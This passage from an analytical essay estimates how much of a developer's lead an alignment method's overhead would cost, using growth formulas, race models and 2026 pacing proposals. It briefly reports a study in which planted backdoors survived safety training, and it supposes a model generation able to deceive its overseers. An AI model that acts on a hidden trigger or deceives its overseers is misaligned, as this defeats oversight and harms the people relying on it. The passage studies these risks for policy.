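All these targets are also easier than the one competitiveness requires. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon, or picks the cooperative answer in a questionnaire, may still not do what its overseers want when it works alone for a day on something they can't check. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained could not do such work, so nobody could have tested them on it. A low overhead for refusals sets no upper limit on the overhead for this harder goal.

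One fault in Canale's study, a planted backdoor, resembles the harder goal. The backdoor makes the model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. When the trainers knew the trigger, they removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples. When they didn't know it and used general safety training, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. Those four sizes have no overhead figure because the training never reached the target.

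## How an overhead becomes a lost lead

Hubinger defines a method as training competitive if a team can adopt it without losing its lead. A lead is measured in time, but the overheads described so far are measured in compute, data or human work. Converting an overhead into lost time requires knowing how fast developers' resources grow.

### The price in months

*Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computation, a developer's effective compute doubles although the chips are the same. Suppose it grows by a factor g every year. On the day an unaligned project has just enough to reach some level of capability, an aligned project with the same resources needs f times as much. It has to wait t years for growth to supply the rest, so g^t = f and

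t = ln f / ln g.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone multiply effective compute by about six each year. At that rate, effective compute doubles every 4.6 months, so an overhead of f = 2 causes a delay of 4.6 months.

Developers also get more chips. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forecast of how AI will speed up AI research, uses a projection in which compute grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Multiplying this by the sixfold gain from algorithms gives a g of about 16.8.

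The pace may have risen since. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought much of the speedup came from AI doing research. If the doubling applies to the combined rate, ln g doubles, so every delay halves.

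| Overhead factor f | Algorithms only, g = 6 | With more hardware, g = 16.8 | Twice that pace, g = 282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| 1.5 | 2.7 months | 1.7 months | 26 days |
| 2 | 4.6 months | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 10 | 15 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 46 months | 29 months | 15 months |

The last column is the least certain. METR's interval for the speedup, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is about 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the delay for f = 2 between 30 and 69 days.

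Some evidence favors the first column for a single training run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not only from more compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* from IT之家. He also said Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the compute used in training runs hardly grows, hardware contributes little to g.

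Comparing countries gives a rough check. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese labs, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Setting f to 16 and t to 13 months in the formula gives a g of about 13, which falls between the first two columns.

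In all these figures, f applies to the total cost of training. At g = 6, for example, the adversarial training in the previous section would take 19 days off a developer's lead if safety training were 1% of that total, and a year if it were half.

### Assumptions behind the formula

Under the formula, the same overhead factor delays every model by the same amount of time. A developer with f = 2 on every model is 4.6 months late with each one, but the delay doesn't accumulate over generations. If the overhead is additive, the delay shrinks as systems get larger. With the invented figures from the first section, 50 extra units delay a 100-unit system by 2.7 months but a 10,000-unit system by only a day.

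It also assumes that the developer can't buy more compute. A developer who can will spend money instead of losing time. Even without new chips, a developer can move compute from research to training. If final training runs use 10% of a company's R&D compute, doubling their compute takes about a ninth of the compute from everything else. If research also slows by a ninth, the company loses about 40 days of progress for every year this continues. The loss is less than 4.6 months at first, but it reaches that total after three and a half years and keeps growing.

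New algorithms must help the aligned method as much as they help the benchmark. If each new algorithm breaks the method, the time researchers spend repairing it adds to the delay. Human labelling also adds to the delay. Five weeks of labelling take five weeks whether g is 6 or 282, so the overseers' time becomes a larger part of the delay when progress speeds up.

Capability is also hard to measure on one scale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He compared this loss with a general index of ability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, and scored 137. The mismatch between loss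 and score comes largely from reinforcement learning. A developer whose aligned method slightly worsens pretraining might therefore catch up later. If the method handicaps reinforcement learning, the developer could fall far behind despite an excellent pretraining loss.

The most doubtful assumption is that a late model doesn't slow down research. If developers use each model to build the next, a delay can grow. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated a rule that makes developers wait before they use a new model for research. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. Both delays were more than twice the wait, but they stayed moderate because research continued on the previous model, which was only slightly worse. An overhead that makes every model late could have a similar effect,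 in which case the table understates the delay.

### The leads developers have

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk itself estimates a lag about two months longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so open-weight models probably lag the best closed models by a similar amount.

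Turned around, the formula gives the largest overhead factor a lead can absorb, f = g^t.

| Lead | Largest f at g = 6 | At g = 16.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 9 months | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| 12 months | 6 | 17 |

A leading US company could therefore take on a 10% overhead and usually stay ahead of its US rivals. With a 100% overhead, it would often lose first place in the US but keep its lead over Chinese companies. With an overhead factor of 10, it would be behind nearly everyone.

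If the leader is ahead because it has R times as much effective compute as its nearest rival, it stays ahead as long as f is smaller than R, however fast progress is. Its lead is ln R / ln g years and the overhead delays it by ln f / ln g years, so a higher g shortens both in the same proportion. The shorter delays in the first table therefore don't mean that the leader can absorb a larger overhead when progress is faster.

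### Why a costly method might lose

Christiano argued that no developer can adopt an uncompetitive alignment method alone. If aligned systems are less efficient, developers have to give up efficiency to keep reliable control. By default, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from someone who wants an unaligned AI. Regulation could prevent this, but Christiano thought it would be very hard to enforce within one country and harder still between countries, because a country that handicaps its own AI industry may lose to a less careful one. He expected society to accept some overhead for alignment, but a larger overhead makes coordination harder, and he wanted researchers to make coordination as easy as they could.

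This argument is open to dispute on whether a modest advantage in efficiency decides who builds the most powerful systems, and on whether developers and governments can coordinate given the extra compute and data that aligned training turns out to need.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

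The model is easy to restate in months. Say that full use of the aligned method costs D months, partial use costs sD, and the leader is Δ months ahead of a single follower. Both teams know all this. If the leader chooses safety s₁, the follower can overtake it by choosing anything below s₁ − Δ/D. The follower gains from this only if its own chance of a safe victory is worth more to it than the leader's, which means

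s₁ − Δ/D > (1 − e)s₁, or s₁ > Δ/(eD).

The most safety the leader can choose without provoking the follower is therefore Δ/(eD), or 1 if that is larger. With a lead of two months and g = 6, the chance of disaster is:

| Overhead of full safety, f | Delay D | Disaster if e = 1 | Disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 2.7 months | 26% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.6 months | 57% | 14% |
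| 10 | 15.4 months | 87% | 74% |

In this model, Christiano's argument holds only when the overhead is larger than the lead. A smaller overhead does no harm. With a larger one, even a leader who would prefer complete safety gives up some of it, because otherwise a more reckless rival would win. Enmity between the competitors matters nearly as much as the overhead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can make the race more dangerous, and that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can tell exactly how much safety it would have to sacrifice to catch up.

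The model has one winner and one moment of victory, while real companies sell competing products for years. It assumes that half the delay gives half the safety. It also assumes that teams agree about the danger, but a real developer who believes that the benchmark is harmless will see no reason to accept the overhead of another method, and may win by avoiding it.

### Spending a lead

A leader can use a slower method for as long as its lead lasts, and Anthropic has recently given up time for safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. In November the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used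 the time to move staff to security and monitoring and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful leader also changes what its rivals do. When new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. Amodei calls this a race to the top and thinks it works best when the careful company is in the lead. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

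Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it actually starts, and that products kept shipping on schedule. This is a fair objection to treating the delay as evidence of sacrifice, but it matters less to whether a leader can give up some of its lead. Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors, so it evidently considered this a real risk.

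When rivals build on the leader's work, a delay also shrinks the lead less than it seems to. ChinaTalk calls this way of following "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. Chinese labs train on the outputs of US models, buy datasets that have become cheaper, and copy methods that others have shown to work. IFP estimates that training on US outputs alone recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months by which the Chinese labs would otherwise trail.

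Suppose, in an idealised case, that the followers stay 6.5 months behind the leader as long as they can draft, but would reach any given capability on their own within 13 months of the leader's original date. An overhead that delays the leader by three months then delays the followers by three months too, so the lead is unchanged. Only the part of a delay beyond 6.5 months reduces the lead, which disappears at 13 months. At the growth rate implied by IFP's figures, delays of 6.5 and 13 months correspond to overhead factors of 4 and 16.

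Real followers would copy the leader less perfectly than this, and ChinaTalk expects limits on US compute to shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Rival US companies a few weeks behind depend much less on copying and would move ahead. Anthropic reported early evidence that its new safeguards against copying cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, the lead should widen towards 13 months, but the leader's delays would then reduce it from the first day.

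Leaders may also be unwilling to give up any of their lead. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she examined imply that a larger lead is always better. She attributes this more to anxiety than to measurements, since China can look ahead in electricity or talent while its models remain months behind. If she is right, the tables above show how much of its lead a leader could give up, but it may agree to give up almost none.

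### What customers will pay for

Customers want reliability as well as efficiency. Suppose a task costs 1 unit with the benchmark system and 2 with the aligned one, and a failure costs the customer 100. If the benchmark system fails on 2% of tasks and the aligned system on 0.5%, the expected cost per task is 3 with the benchmark system and 2.5 with the aligned one. The customer should choose the aligned system although it is twice as expensive to run. A developer with such customers may earn more than its rivals, and could use the extra money to pay for the overhead.

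This works for failures that customers notice and suffer from themselves. A rare catastrophe would mostly harm other people, and a customer who never sees one has no reason to pay to prevent it. Customers also can't easily tell a reliable system from one that has learned to look reliable, which is the fault that many aligned methods are meant to remove. The market's response to Anthropic's delay doesn't settle the matter. The shares rose about 7% that morning, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock by the close that day.

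### A rule that binds everyone

If every developer has the same overhead, none falls behind because of it. In the race model, with a two-month lead, full enmity and an aligned method with f = 2, the leader chose a safety level of 43%. If a law requires at least 50% from both teams, the follower can't go below that, so the leader can use its whole lead to exceed the minimum and choose 93%. For f = 10, the same law raises the leader's safety level from 13% to 63%.

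If the law binds only the leader, it backfires. The leader must choose a safety level of at least 50%, which delays it by 2.3 months, more than its lead. The follower can then overtake it with a safety level of 7%. If the leader were seven months ahead, it could choose complete safety and stay ahead, since that would delay it by only 4.6 months. Whether a national rule is dangerous therefore depends on how far the leader is ahead of developers the rule doesn't cover.

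Amodei proposes a rule of this general kind for the United States, under which a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. A wait of 60 to 90 days is equivalent to an overhead factor of 1.3 to 1.6 at g = 6, or 1.6 to 2 at g = 16.8. If a law can impose such a wait, developers could also bear an alignment overhead of that size, provided that all of them did.

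The wait before deployment doesn't offset that overhead, though. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a version in which the clock starts when the developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. The developer can run tests and inspections during the wait without losing more time, but extra alignment training changes the weights and restarts the clock. Under such a rule, Hubinger's inspections would put a developer at almost no relative disadvantage, but the rule would do little for a method that doubles the cost of training.

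annawang chose not to delay training itself because algorithms keep improving in the meantime, so the next run would make a larger jump. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a simulation with a similar implication. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research goes on, though Lifland thinks this slightly too low. An overhead factor of 1.23 also costs six weeks at g = 6, but it does so for every model, and better algorithms don't win the time back.

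Lifland considers Amodei's waiting period helpful but too short. In the simulation, applying it to every improvement from January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years. Since the US lead is much shorter than that, he wants a pause and an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because of AI's benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. In the race model's terms, Amodei assumes high enmity between countries, and Lifland assumes D is far longer than any lead.

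Others doubt that the companies would obey the spirit of such rules. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a developer could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without reducing any risk. The same commentary describes the US lead over China as large enough for reasonable precautions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wants to go much further and ban AI too powerful for people to control.

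A cap on compute might help alignment methods that need extra compute more than a waiting period would. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest capping the compute that companies use to improve capabilities and letting them use the rest for safety. If an aligned method's extra compute counted as safety work, a company at its cap could use the method without cutting the compute it uses for capabilities. But companies would then try to relabel capabilities work as safety. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities than too little, and under a strict count an aligned training run might use up the cap faster than an unaligned one.

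### How much delay to expect

In a 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company, Christiano predicted that developers would put 5% to 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks looked significant but subtle, he expected concern about them to delay AI by three to six months. In the typical case where things were heading for disaster, he expected a delay of one to two years, partly because tests would by then have produced frightening evidence. He thought longer delays would be hard for institutional and political reasons.

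Alfour expected 1% to 5% and doubted that the money would buy much. He argued that funders have trouble recognising useful alignment research, and that outsiders can't easily tell it from spending on public relations.

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic used 6% of its AI research compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, which is near the bottom of Christiano's range. Safety research often needs less compute than training does, so the share of staff or money may be higher. If a developer diverts a share x of its effective compute from capabilities, f is 1/(1 − x). At g = 6, diverting 6% then delays the developer by about 13 days, and diverting 50% by 4.6 months.

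Converted by the formula, the proposals and forecasts compare as follows:

| Source of delay | Length | Equivalent f at g = 6 | At g = 16.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60–90 days | 1.3–1.6 | 1.6–2.0 |
| Christiano, subtle risks | 3–6 months | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–4.1 |
| Christiano, typical bad case | 1–2 years | 6–36 | 17–282 |

Christiano separately guessed that society could cope with aligned AI at up to twice the cost. This fits his forecast for subtle risks fairly well, but the forecast for the bad case would allow far more expensive methods. Amodei has a similar period in mind, writing in a September 2026 essay quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting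 period would not gain that much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment theorist, put the need at about the same level in an article on Arbital. He proposed that a responsible project in a hurry would take at least 50% longer than one that cuts every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. For a project that would otherwise take three years, this adds at least 18 months, equivalent to f = 15 at g = 6. The figure doesn't come from measurements, and much of the added time would go to careful work that more compute can't replace. But if the estimate is right, the delay exceeds every current lead in the table of leads, and only Christiano's bad case would provide enough time.

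A single number for the delay may also mislead. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Safety tax functions* (2024), suggested treating the resources needed for safety as a function of the system's capability. Suppose the overhead is 10% for most generations of models, but tenfold for the first generation that can deceive its overseers. At g = 6, the delay would be 19 days for the ordinary models and 15 months for that one. A company seven months ahead could use the aligned method for years and keep its lead, then lose it on the first model able to deceive its overseers, when alignment matters most.
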